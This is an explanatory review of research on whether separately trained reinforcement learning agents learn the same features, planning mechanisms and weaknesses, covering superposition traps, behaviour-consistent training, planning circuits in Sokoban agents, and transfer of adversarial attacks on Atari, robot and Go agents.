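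The closest case to ordinary seed variation comes from a larger PPO task with 16 features in 8 dimensions. Ten runs combined five seeds with two types of controller, the part of the network that reads the features, and every agent started with a 10% chance of choosing E. By the end of training, E earned less reward than S in three runs, and the agent was choosing it less and less often. E still earned more in six runs, and in one the difference was too small to judge. Agents that differed only in their seed were therefore heading towards different policies, although training stopped before it was clear whether the difference would last. No such reversal appeared with 32 or 64 features.

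In a task with four stages, all 60 agents with two dimensions came to earn less by advancing than by leaving early, whether they started with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of trying to advance. So limited space can also produce the same failure in every run, regardless of the starting point.

### Replay

A replay buffer can weaken the feedback, because it keeps training the network on actions the agent has stopped choosing. In the three-feature model, the trap disappears if the buffer keeps the share of E in the training data above the tipping point even when the agent always chooses S. With a reward difference of 0.5 and a buffer split evenly between the actions, at least 87% of the training data would have to come from the buffer to remove the trap. If the buffer contained only E, 44% would be enough.

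Shi and colleagues tried a related method on two simulated control tasks. They gave neglected phases of each task more weight in the replay data. With TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans using a learned model, the average return rose from 749 to 863 on one task and from 177 to 206 on the other. With the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, the return barely changed on the first task and fell from 40 to 29 on the second. They note that such gains do not show that superposition caused the original problem.

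One of their own experiments supports this caution. They temporarily let agents start from later stages of the four-stage task, which raised the final return in all 20 pairs of runs even when they froze the part of the network that encodes the features. Broader experience can therefore help an agent make better use of its existing features without changing them.

### Training runs to behave alike

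Another approach is to make runs behave alike in the first place. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose training agents both to score well and to act like agents from other runs of the same setup. They measure the divergence between runs as

$$\mathcal{V}=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi_1(s),\pi_2(s))\big].$$

Here $\pi_1(s)$ and $\pi_2(s)$ are the action probabilities of two independent runs in state $s$, and $D$ is a measure of how far apart they lie. The average covers all pairs of runs and all the states that agents from the setup visit, with frequently visited states counting for more. In their experiments, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over both directions. For a single state,

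$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)=\sum_a\pi_1(a)\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}.$$

This measure is 0 when the two policies are identical and large when one often takes actions that the other almost never takes. A setup whose agents all ignored their observations and acted at random would have a perfect score of 0, so the measure is only meaningful alongside the return.

The method relies on a link between actions and value estimates. Suppose that each run chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how random the choice is. If the two runs' value estimates in a state differ by at most $d$ for any action, then

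$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)\le\frac{2d}{\alpha}.$$

In the proof, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the sum of two terms. One is the difference in value divided by the temperature $\alpha$, and the other comes from the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1. Neither term can exceed $d/\alpha$, so for any chosen $\kappa$, a temperature of at least $d/\kappa$ keeps the divergence below $2\kappa$.

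For example, suppose one run's agent values two actions at 1 and 0, and the other run's agent values them at 0 and 1, so that $d=1$. At a temperature of 0.1, each agent takes its higher-valued action more than 99.9% of the time, and the divergence is about 10. At a temperature of 10, each takes its higher-valued action only 52.5% of the time, and the divergence is 0.005.

A run has no access to other runs' value estimates, so Hussing and colleagues use the disagreement between two value networks, called critics, that many algorithms already train in each run. Their method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), raises the temperature in states where the critics disagree and lowers it as they come to agree. Across tasks, early disagreement between the critics predicted disagreement between runs fairly well ($R^2=0.77$).

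### Results on 18 control tasks

Hussing and colleagues added QED to two algorithms, a version of SAC and a more stable related algorithm called MAD-SAC, and trained ten seeds per task on 18 simulated control tasks. QED reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude. Moderate settings left the return about the same, while the strictest lowered it by about 5% with MAD-SAC and more than 10% with SAC. With MAD-SAC, the variation in return between runs also fell by up to half.

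Part of the fall in divergence could come simply from the policies choosing actions more randomly. For two bell-shaped action distributions of equal width $\sigma$, with centres a distance $m$ apart, the KL divergence is $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so doubling the width cuts it to a quarter even if the centres don't move. But Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between the actions themselves, which fell substantially.

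Of three ordinary agents trained to make a simulated cheetah run, one began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. Three agents trained with QED all began with a wide jump. In tasks with many joints, however, the divergence often remained above 1, which the researchers consider too high for consistent behaviour over many steps.

### Do runs that behave alike also work alike?

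Hussing and colleagues compared actions and value estimates, but not internal features. Under their bound, two runs can behave similarly and still differ greatly. In the example with a temperature of 10, the runs act almost identically but rank the two actions in opposite orders.

The same is true of features in the three-feature model. Shi and colleagues added a bonus for random behaviour, which works much like a fixed temperature. With a bonus weight of 0.5, runs choose E either 27% or 95% of the time, instead of never or always. Their behaviour is more alike, but one run still stores features 1 and 2 together and the other stores 2 and 3 together.

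With a weight of 2.5, training has only one possible outcome, so all runs learn the same features. But the agent then chooses E only about 65% of the time and earns about −0.03, less than it would in the trap. QED lowers the temperature during training to avoid a lasting loss of reward like this.

Agents that act alike collect similar data, which is some reason to expect them to learn similar features. In the three-feature model, the policy completely determines which features overlap. It doesn't in the four-feature version, where two different representations fit the data equally well when the agent chooses each action half the time. With one, S yields 0.5 more reward than E, and with the other, E yields 1.5 more than S.

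Agents with the same features can also behave differently. Shi and colleagues froze a representation in which features 1 and 2 shared a direction, then trained separate networks to read it. In one test, networks trained with 10% of observations from E made S the better-paying action by 0.10 on average, while networks trained on an even split made E better by 0.05.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues analysed a simple model, without reinforcement learning, in which two networks are trained on different objectives. They proved that, with enough data, the networks agree on which pairs of inputs are more alike, but not on how far apart the inputs are. Some of the paper's predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theory's assumptions.

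Researchers could use QED to test directly whether reinforcement learning agents that behave similarly also learn similar features. They could train ten runs with QED and ten without, record every network's activations on the same states, and compare them using representation similarity measures. If similar behaviour does lead to similar features, activations should be more alike across the QED runs than across the ordinary runs. Disabling matching components in each network would then show whether the agents also use those features in the same way.

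## Sokoban agents: is the same planning mechanism found in separately trained networks?

Two teams separately trained agents to play the puzzle game Sokoban. Both found a plan in the agent's activations that predicts where the boxes will go, and both could change the agent's route by editing that plan. One team then traced how the network builds the plan, down to individual weights. It did most of that work on a single checkpoint, but a more limited check found the main parts of the mechanism in four other runs.

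### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The player therefore has to look many moves ahead to succeed.

Both teams used an architecture called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in game simulator or search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. A layer updates its memory using kernels, small grids of weights that combine the numbers at a square with those at neighbouring squares.

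A DRC($D$,$N$) agent has $D$ layers and runs through all of them $N$ times before each action. Each pass is called a tick. DRC(3,3), DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) agents all make nine layer updates per action.

DRC agents solve more levels when researchers make them wait for the first few steps, which suggests they use the extra time to plan. But behaviour alone can't show what the network computes in that time.

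### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

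Each has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". Because "never" is correct for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1 instead of accuracy, averaging it over the five answers. The main probes used only the 32 numbers the network stores for the given square, while baseline probes used the contents of that square on the board.

| Prediction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
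|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box push direction | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The baseline is easy to beat because one square's contents give little information about the rest of the board. When the probes could also use the eight surrounding squares, the baselines rose to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the scores from the activations (at least 0.88 and 0.94).

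The agent's plan is like a map, with an arrow on each square that the agent or a box will cross. The agent doesn't seem to store the plan as a list of moves, because probes that used a layer's entire memory to predict the action a given number of steps ahead did only a little better than their baseline.

When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predicted arrows became steadily more accurate over the 15 ticks. In specially built levels, the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor it would need later. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridors were shortest and three when they were longest.

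### Changing the agent's route

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

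| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in the right places, though the gap is still large in most rows. Edits could also help the agent. In another 200 levels that it failed without extra thinking time, adding the right arrows let it solve many.

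Bush and colleagues repeated the probing and editing with five seeds but did not retrain the agent for each seed. The standard deviations of the single-square F1 scores, all below 0.001, show that the probes are reliable, but not that another DRC(3,3) agent would give similar scores.

### DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and a network without memory

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues examined one agent with each of three other architectures. These are separate training runs, but their architectures also differ from the main agent's, so they can't show the effect of changing only the seed.

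The DRC(1,9) agent solved 84.9% of unseen levels. Probes read both kinds of arrow far more accurately from its single layer than from the board. Edits to the agent's path were very successful, while edits to the boxes' paths worked less often, but still more often than the random control.

The DRC(9,1) agent solved 94.2% of levels and held its plan in only a few layers. The arrows marking the boxes' paths were clear in layers 6 to 8, and those marking the agent's own path were clear in layers 8 and 9. Edits to the boxes' paths worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

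The third agent was a ResNet, a network with no memory between steps. It had 24 blocks of layers, and its plan became clearer from block to block. The boxes' arrows were clearest around block 10 and the agent's around block 16. Edits also changed this agent's route, most reliably when made in the first block. For this agent and DRC(9,1), the researchers had to make the edits four times as strong.

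### A second team's agent

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) agents. They used five seeds and picked one of the resulting networks for detailed study. It differs from the agent that Bush and colleagues studied in more than its seed:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and algorithm | DRC(3,3), IMPALA | DRC(3,3), IMPALA |
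| Training levels | 900,000 from the Boxoban collection | The same set |
| Input | Symbols on an 8 × 8 grid | Coloured pixels on a 10 × 10 grid, including the outer walls |
| Length of training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Can the agent choose to stand still? | Yes | No |
| Unseen levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The two networks are independent, but the papers share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their main probes from Bush and colleagues. This overlap makes the results easier to compare, but both teams could also have missed the same things.

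On hard levels, the F1 score was 0.86 for the boxes' directions and 0.72 for the agent's. The box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used a more precise edit. Where Bush and colleagues always added the same amount of a probe's direction $p$ to the activations $h$, they added only as much as they needed for the probe's output to reach a chosen level $\alpha$:

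$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p).$$

The researchers also set the outputs for the other answers to zero. Editing a box's arrow changed the box's next move as intended 49% of the time. Many failures occurred when the edit called for a push that would have made the level unsolvable, which the agent seemed to resist. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

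Edits to the agent's own arrows had much less effect. They succeeded 7% of the time, or 21% when any alternative direction counted as a success, whereas Bush and colleagues had redirected their agent in at least 90% of levels. The networks may differ, but the gap could also come from differences between the tests. Bush and colleagues also blocked the short route at every step, and their success rate for the agent's path fell sharply when they didn't. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in hard levels where the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes. Running the same test on both networks would show whether they differ.

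The 2024 paper tested one behaviour across several training seeds. Its main agent could not stand still, and sometimes walked in a circle early in a level before touching a box. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that the agent used them to gain time to think. The researchers then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, with three seeds for each penalty size. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so instead of walking in circles.

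### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied the main network from the 2024 paper again and traced the plan to individual channels. The evidence in the three Sokoban papers therefore comes mainly from two DRC(3,3) networks.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. They found 20 that show where boxes will move, each for a single direction, and 10 that do the same for the agent. Another 29 combine several directions. They call all 59 "path channels". If a box will move down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two.

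Taufeeque and colleagues describe how the network fills in these channels:

1. **Starting the path.** Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate path channels on the squares next to them. One piece of the path starts at a box and another at a target.
2. **Extending it.** Other kernels copy the activation to the next square in the channel's direction. They work forward from boxes and backward from targets until the pieces meet.
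3. **Turning.** Weaker kernels pass activation to a channel for a different direction. Because they are weaker, the path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.
4. **Stopping.** Walls, boxes and targets add negative values, which keep the path from running through them.
5. **Pruning dead ends.** The extension kernels also carry negative values back along a blocked path. This weakens it and allows an alternative to emerge.
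6. **Choosing a path.** If two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.
7. **Acting.** The network copies the box's path into the agent's channels. Four further channels pick out the next move, and another four spread it across the board for the output layers to read.

A box may need to cross the same square twice in different directions. The network stores the later move in separate long-term channels, which hold moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. These channels are not part of the competition, so the later move survives until the agent has made the earlier one.

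### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the channel labels by erasing what the channels carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

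Editing the channels directly worked at least as well as editing through probes. Edits to the boxes' channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using the 2024 probes. For the agent, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers say the agent's rate was lower because its channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and they had not excluded moves where it was.

They also tested individual steps of the mechanism. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. To test pruning, they found cases across 512 levels where part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

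The explanation also led to a fix. The original agent could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the activation faded along the path. Multiplying the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 × 25.

The researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's channels, and they don't know how the agent decides to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle slightly can also change the chosen plan for no obvious reason.

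### Is this search?

The papers differ on whether the agents search for a plan or just improve one. Bush and colleagues watched the arrows develop and thought the process strongly resembled a search that works from both ends and on several boxes at once. In some levels the agent started with a short but impossible route and replaced it with a longer one that worked. This evidence comes from selected examples in hand-built levels.

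The 2024 paper defines search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time or compared their values. The thinking time a level required also did not track how much work A\*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense.

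Their later work weakens that conclusion because it shows two complete routes active at once and a mechanism that chooses between them. But the choice depends on activation strength, which is not the same as expected reward. In one test, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, each two squares short of the target, and the network chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one. It normally finds short routes only because they connect sooner. Whether this counts as search depends on whether activation strength counts as a value.

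### Four more training runs

To test whether the mechanism was specific to one network, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) agents trained with different seeds. To save time, they labelled channels automatically rather than by hand, counting a channel as part of the plan if its activation predicted future moves in some direction almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

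The method found 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each new network and 38 in the main one. All five networks had both short-term and long-term channels. These counts are approximate because the method's box and agent labels for the main network matched the hand labels with an F1 score of only 0.74.

The researchers then averaged the kernels that connect the box channels. In every network, the averages showed the pattern that extends a path forward and backward. This result was not guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the channels by what they predicted, without looking at the weights. The averages may hide variation, since even in the main network most of the individual kernels for downward moves did not match the ideal pattern exactly.

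The evidence for the winner-takes-all mechanism is slightly less clear. The expected pattern of weights appears in "most networks" according to the text, but in all of them according to a figure caption. The weights of the four new networks look consistent with the mechanism, but the paper includes no erasing or editing experiments on them to test whether the mechanism controls the agent's moves.

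### What recurs and what was mapped once

| Finding | DRC(3,3) networks | Other Sokoban networks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict future moves | All six | DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1), DRC(1,1) and two ResNets |
| Editing the plan changes the agent's moves | Both networks tested | DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and one ResNet |
| Kernels extend paths in both directions | All five that Taufeeque and colleagues examined | Not tested |
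| Weights fit winner-takes-all | Most or all of the same five | Not tested |
| Experiments confirm pruning and winner-takes-all | One | Not tested |
| Hand-made labels for all 96 channels | One | Not tested |

The best-supported general finding is that these agents contain a readable plan that affects their actions. This finding held across different seeds, inputs, training lengths and architectures. The evidence for the extension kernels is narrower, because all five networks came from one team and shared one architecture.

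The channel labels apply only to the main network. Its channel 17 in the middle layer represents boxes moving down, but another run could use channel 5 for this. The automatic method also had to allow for channels whose maps are shifted by a square or two, or whose activations have the opposite sign. The channels' functions recur across runs but their numbers don't, so anyone who wanted to edit the plan in a new network would have to find its channels first.

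The agreement may be due in large part to the architecture. All of these networks, including the ResNets, keep a separate set of activations for each square, which makes it natural to store a plan as arrows on a map. Sokoban also suits planning from both ends, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. A network that compressed the board into a single list of numbers might plan differently, or not at all.

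Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on a small version of Pac-Man and found little sign that it represented agent approach direction, which they had probed for in Sokoban. Probes worked better when they predicted only the squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The agent seemed to plan as far as a nearby goal, such as a power pill, and to revise large parts of its plan as it went. In chess, Jenner and colleagues (2024), cited by Taufeeque and colleagues, found evidence of look-ahead in the network Leela Chess Zero. This suggests that learned look-ahead is not unique to Sokoban, but it isn't evidence that a chess network would build its plans with the same mechanism.

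## Do weaknesses found in one agent appear in others?

Nobody knows whether another run of the Minecraft agent VPT would also attack villagers. Whether a finding holds across runs matters more for failures than for most other findings. If a weakness comes from the task or the training data, most runs should share it, and testing one agent can reveal a problem with all of them. If it comes from one set of weights, retraining may remove it and introduce a different one.

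Researchers usually test this by finding an attack that makes one agent fail and trying it on another. If the second agent also fails, the attack has transferred. Experiments with Atari games, simulated robots and the board game Go have all found some transfer. But an attack is often much less effective against the second agent, even when that agent has a very similar weakness.

### How to measure transfer

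An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an agent's input, chosen to make the agent perform badly. For images, researchers typically limit how much each pixel can change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\eta_p$ is the change to pixel $p$, the limit is

$$|\eta_p|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every pixel }p.$$

An adversarial policy controls another player or person in the agent's environment and uses ordinary actions to lead the agent into situations it handles badly. It does not tamper with the agent's input.

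Suppose $F_A$ is a set of inputs that make agent $A$ fail. The transfer rate to agent $B$ is the share of them on which $B$ fails as well:

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{|\{x\in F_A: B\text{ fails on }x\}|}{|F_A|}.$$

The rate can be high from $A$ to $B$ and low from $B$ to $A$. A high rate needs a baseline, because $B$ might fail just as often on similar inputs that nobody had selected for their effect on $A$. A low rate may mean that $B$ does not have the weakness, or that it has a version that attacks designed for $A$ do not trigger. Only a new search for attacks on $B$ can distinguish these possibilities.

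### Atari agents with different seeds and algorithms

Each reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, so two runs could plausibly have quite different weaknesses. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used three algorithms (DQN and the policy-gradient methods A3C and TRPO) and trained five agents from different initial weights for each combination of game and algorithm.

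Attackers with direct access to an agent's network could often cut its score by half or more with perturbations limited to $\epsilon=0.001$. Standard image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a change this small disappears when the image is saved. It can affect only a network that receives the unrounded numbers.

Huang and colleagues then attacked each agent with perturbations computed for a different one. These did less damage than perturbations computed for the agent itself, and they did less when the other agent was trained with a different algorithm than when it differed only in its seed. Perturbations computed for a different algorithm could still lower the score significantly in most games. When the attack changed a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel slightly, they were in most cases nearly as damaging as those computed for the agent itself.

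The order of vulnerability among the algorithms matches the pattern for attention in Atari agents. DQN agents were the most vulnerable overall, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They also coped worse than A2C and PPO agents with recoloured bricks in Breakout.

These results apply only to runs that learned well. Huang and colleagues kept only agents that scored within 80% of the maximum, and at most three per combination of game and algorithm, so at least 24 of the 60 runs were left out. Only one run qualified for Seaquest with A3C, which left no second seed to test. All the agents had the same network architecture and screen processing, so their common weaknesses could come from that design as easily as from the games.

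### Sensitive directions shared between games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether perturbations also transfer from one game to another. The agents used double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Korkmaz looked for "high-sensitivity directions", meaning patterns of pixel changes that sharply reduce an agent's score when random changes of the same size do not. The measure of damage is

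$$\text{impact}=\frac{\text{normal score}-\text{score with perturbation}}{\text{normal score}-\text{worst score}},$$

where the worst score is what the agent gets by always taking the worst possible action. An impact of 0% means no damage, and 100% means that the agent did as badly as possible.

Each direction came from a single screen, and Korkmaz applied it to every screen of another episode, either in the same game or in a different one:

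| Game | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game | Direction from another game, second search method | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 76% | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| RoadRunner | 96% | 82% | 92% | 3% |
| JamesBond | 61% | 91% | 30% | 4% |
| CrazyClimber | 98% | 99% | 4% | 5% |
| TimePilot | 52% | 31% | 2% | 3% |
| Pong | 100% | 95% | 97% | 5% |

With the first search method, directions from other games did far more damage than noise in all six games, but with the second, they did no more damage than noise in three of the six. The search method therefore affects how widely a weakness seems to be shared.

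Some directions also pushed the agent towards one action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that changed became the same action, which left the agent stuck. In JamesBond, the agent kept choosing an action that prevented it from jumping far enough over obstacles. Korkmaz argues that these directions correspond to "non-robust features", patterns that help an agent choose actions but that a tiny change can alter. On this view, the environment contains such patterns and any agent trained there is likely to learn them.

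Directions found in ordinary agents also affected agents trained to resist perturbations. Within the same game, the impact was 40% in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong, compared with at most 6% for noise.

This is good evidence that the weaknesses aren't specific to one set of weights, but it doesn't show that they come from the environment. A direction that works in both Pong and RoadRunner can't depend on the rules of either game. It could reflect something common to Atari graphics or the way this family of algorithms and networks processes images. Korkmaz reports consistent results with other variants of DQN's architecture, but all of these agents learn by predicting reward. Repeating the test with policy-gradient agents would help separate the two explanations.

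### Lopsided transfer between simulated robots

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, attacked simulated robots that must move forward without falling. They slightly changed a robot's physical state, such as the position or speed of a joint, and counted the attack as successful if the robot later broke a safety rule. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the rule limited how low its body could sink and how far it could tilt.

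The tested policies came ready-made from a public collection, one for each algorithm. In Hopper, the A2C policy failed on 98% of the states found by attacking the PPO policy and 97% of those found by attacking the TRPO policy. The PPO policy failed on only 13% of the states found by attacking the A2C policy and 23% of those found by attacking the TRPO policy.

The simplest explanation would be that A2C fails in nearly all the states where PPO fails, and in many others. If both searches had covered the same states, the shared failures would make up 98% of PPO's failures and 13% of A2C's, so A2C would have about 7.5 times as many failures (0.98/0.13).

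Another result from Xiong and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation. When they attacked each policy near the states it normally passes through, the search produced failures in 5.27% of simulations for PPO but only 2.18% for A2C.

The difference may arise because each search starts from states that one policy reaches as it moves. A2C may move differently and have little experience of the states that PPO reaches, so it might fall from many of them even without an attack. To check this, researchers could start A2C from unaltered states along PPO's path. Xiong and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the 98% may partly measure how A2C copes with unfamiliar states in general.

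Transfer also varied between robots. For Ant, a four-legged robot, more than 78% of the states found against the DDPG policy made each of the other policies fail. For HalfCheetah, transfer was generally lower, and states found against the SAC policy rarely made the others fail. With one policy per algorithm, these differences could come from the algorithms or the seeds. For example, another A2C run might be as resistant as the PPO policy.

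### Five robots that differ only in their seed

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train five robots, varying only the seed. Each robot learned to load two boxes onto a cart in a simple simulated world. A simulated human moved about on the other side of a road that neither could cross, so the human could affect the robot only through what it observed. The robot received everyone's exact position as numbers, so poor image recognition could not have caused any failures.

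The human moved at random while the robots trained, and all five robots learned to earn close to the maximum reward of 6. Lim and Soh then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. In the worst case, a robot's average reward fell by 126%, to below zero. Rewards can be negative because each time step subtracts 0.005. Most of the drop occurred because the robot stopped moving when the human lingered in a small area near the edge of the map.

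These adversaries often worked on other robots too, but unevenly. An adversary trained against the fourth robot reduced the third robot's average reward by 6.05 points. It also did more damage to the second robot than an adversary trained against that robot did. The five robots shared a weakness, but the seed affected how badly each one failed.

The common part probably came from the training data. A human who picks a new random direction at every step rarely gets far, so the robots had seldom seen a human near the edge. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time and so covered more of the map. The weakness disappeared, and average rewards in all 75 pairings of a robot with an adversary were between 5.27 and 5.60.

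Only the human's movements had changed, which is strong evidence that limited data caused the original problem. The new robots still gave weight to the human's position, so they had not learned to ignore it. Lim and Soh suggest that the robots learned to respond correctly from wider experience.

It isn't clear, however, whether the adversaries in this last test had trained against the new robots or only against the old ones. If it was only the old ones, the result shows that the new robots resist old attacks, but they could still have a similar weakness. Experiments with Go programs show that the difference between resisting old attacks and having no similar weakness can be large.

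### A weakness in the strongest Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and a few hundred visits are enough for superhuman play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

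The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and fails to protect them from capture. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and may detect the threat, which a human player would easily see, only one move before it loses the group.

The same weakness appears in other Go programs, but the adversary wins far less often against them. Without retraining, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few games, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%, so the two programs may be equally vulnerable. Even a few wins are remarkable, because the adversary loses to amateurs and the best humans almost never beat these programs.

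The low rates probably understate how much of the weakness the programs share. The adversary plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, which are often the wrong predictions for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A human can adapt when a program replies differently. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero playing with 100,000 visits per move. The same player won 14 of 15 games against another KataGo-based program on a public server. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

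*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, says that a common cause is more likely than a separate weakness to this attack in each program. The number of programs affected supports this view, because several teams developed them and their networks did not start from the same weights.

### Differences between checkpoints

Wang and colleagues also found that an attack can depend on a particular set of weights. They trained one adversary against KataGo's latest checkpoint and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through its training. Each did better against the checkpoint it had trained against, even though the latest checkpoint was the stronger player.

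An adversary can also become more specialised as it trains. Before finding the ring weakness, the researchers trained an adversary that exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo ended the game too early. This adversary won more than 99% of games against the latest checkpoint playing without search, but its win rate against the older checkpoint dropped to about 22% as it trained.

These checkpoints come from one training run, so they share a seed but differ in how long they were trained. Still, they show that a very high win rate against one set of weights does not guarantee success against another, even within the same run.

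### Defensive training

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo checkpoint with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against defended versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

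Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. For each defended program, they trained at least one new adversary, usually starting from an existing one:

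| Program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (a year of defensive training) | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (1.4 years of defensive training) | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Not given | 78% |

The rows show that none of the defences removed the weakness. We can't rank the defences from these rows, because each program faced a different adversary and the adversaries had different amounts of training.

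After the nine-round defence, the final version of KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to earlier adversaries. Transfer was lopsided, as it had been for Hopper, but here the reason is clear. Later adversaries generally beat earlier versions of KataGo, but later versions had learned to beat earlier adversaries by training against them.

Almost all of the successful new attacks again used rings, but they varied the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. A human could handle all of these variations equally easily. KataGo apparently learned to deal with certain rings without learning what makes rings dangerous in general. Tseng and colleagues also found one unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The adversary that exploited it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

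Replaying old attacks is therefore not enough to check a retrained agent. In May 2023, a developer who tested KataGo only against the original adversary would have concluded that the problem was solved, but training the same adversary further was enough to show that the weakness remained.

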